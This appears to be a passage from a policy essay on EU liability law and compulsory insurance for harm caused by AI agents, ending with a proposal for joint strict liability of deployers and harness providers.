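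EU legislators have so far only partly addressed liability for harm from AI. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and caps of EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for certain other losses. The proposal covered both the company using a system and the one running it in the background, which correspond well to the deployer and the harness provider. The Commission instead proposed a weaker directive in 2022 that would have eased the burden of proof, but dropped it in 2025. New EU product liability rules, which treat software as a product, apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They make manufacturers strictly liable for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job, so they might help a family in the position of Sewell Setzer's but would not help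 the 3,600.

Insurance provides money for remedy when the company has none. Insurers also have a reason to inspect what they cover, as they do with fire risks, and could require a replay function or a test on long CVs before offering a policy. EU motor insurance law shows how this can work for victims. It requires every driver to be insured, lets victims claim directly from the insurer, and has a national body pay when the driver is uninsured.

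Unlike a car crash, a fault in one AI model or default setting can harm people at hundreds of companies in the same week. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. Insurers also have little claims history for setting prices, and a flat premium would give a careless provider no reason to improve. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is running, so people who claim after a bankrupt company stops paying its premiums may get nothing.

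Compulsory insurance looks worthwhile for companies that supply or use agents for high-risk purposes such as recruitment, if the law also lets victims claim directly from the insurer and requires cover to continue for some years after a company closes. A cap would make the risk easier to insure. If a provider could owe EUR 5.5 million for a fault that has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected cost is EUR 110,000 a year before the insurer's own costs. A company of 300 people could probably afford that.

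Strict liability should then apply jointly to the deployer and the harness provider, so that an applicant can claim the whole amount from either. Extending it to every model developer is harder to justify, since a developer can't control what thousands of customers build. But a developer that knew of a relevant fault and didn't disclose it should share the liability, and courts should be able to order it to produce its test results. Without that power, the legal gaps that Rossini finds especially large for developers would remain, because developers hold the evidence needed to close them.
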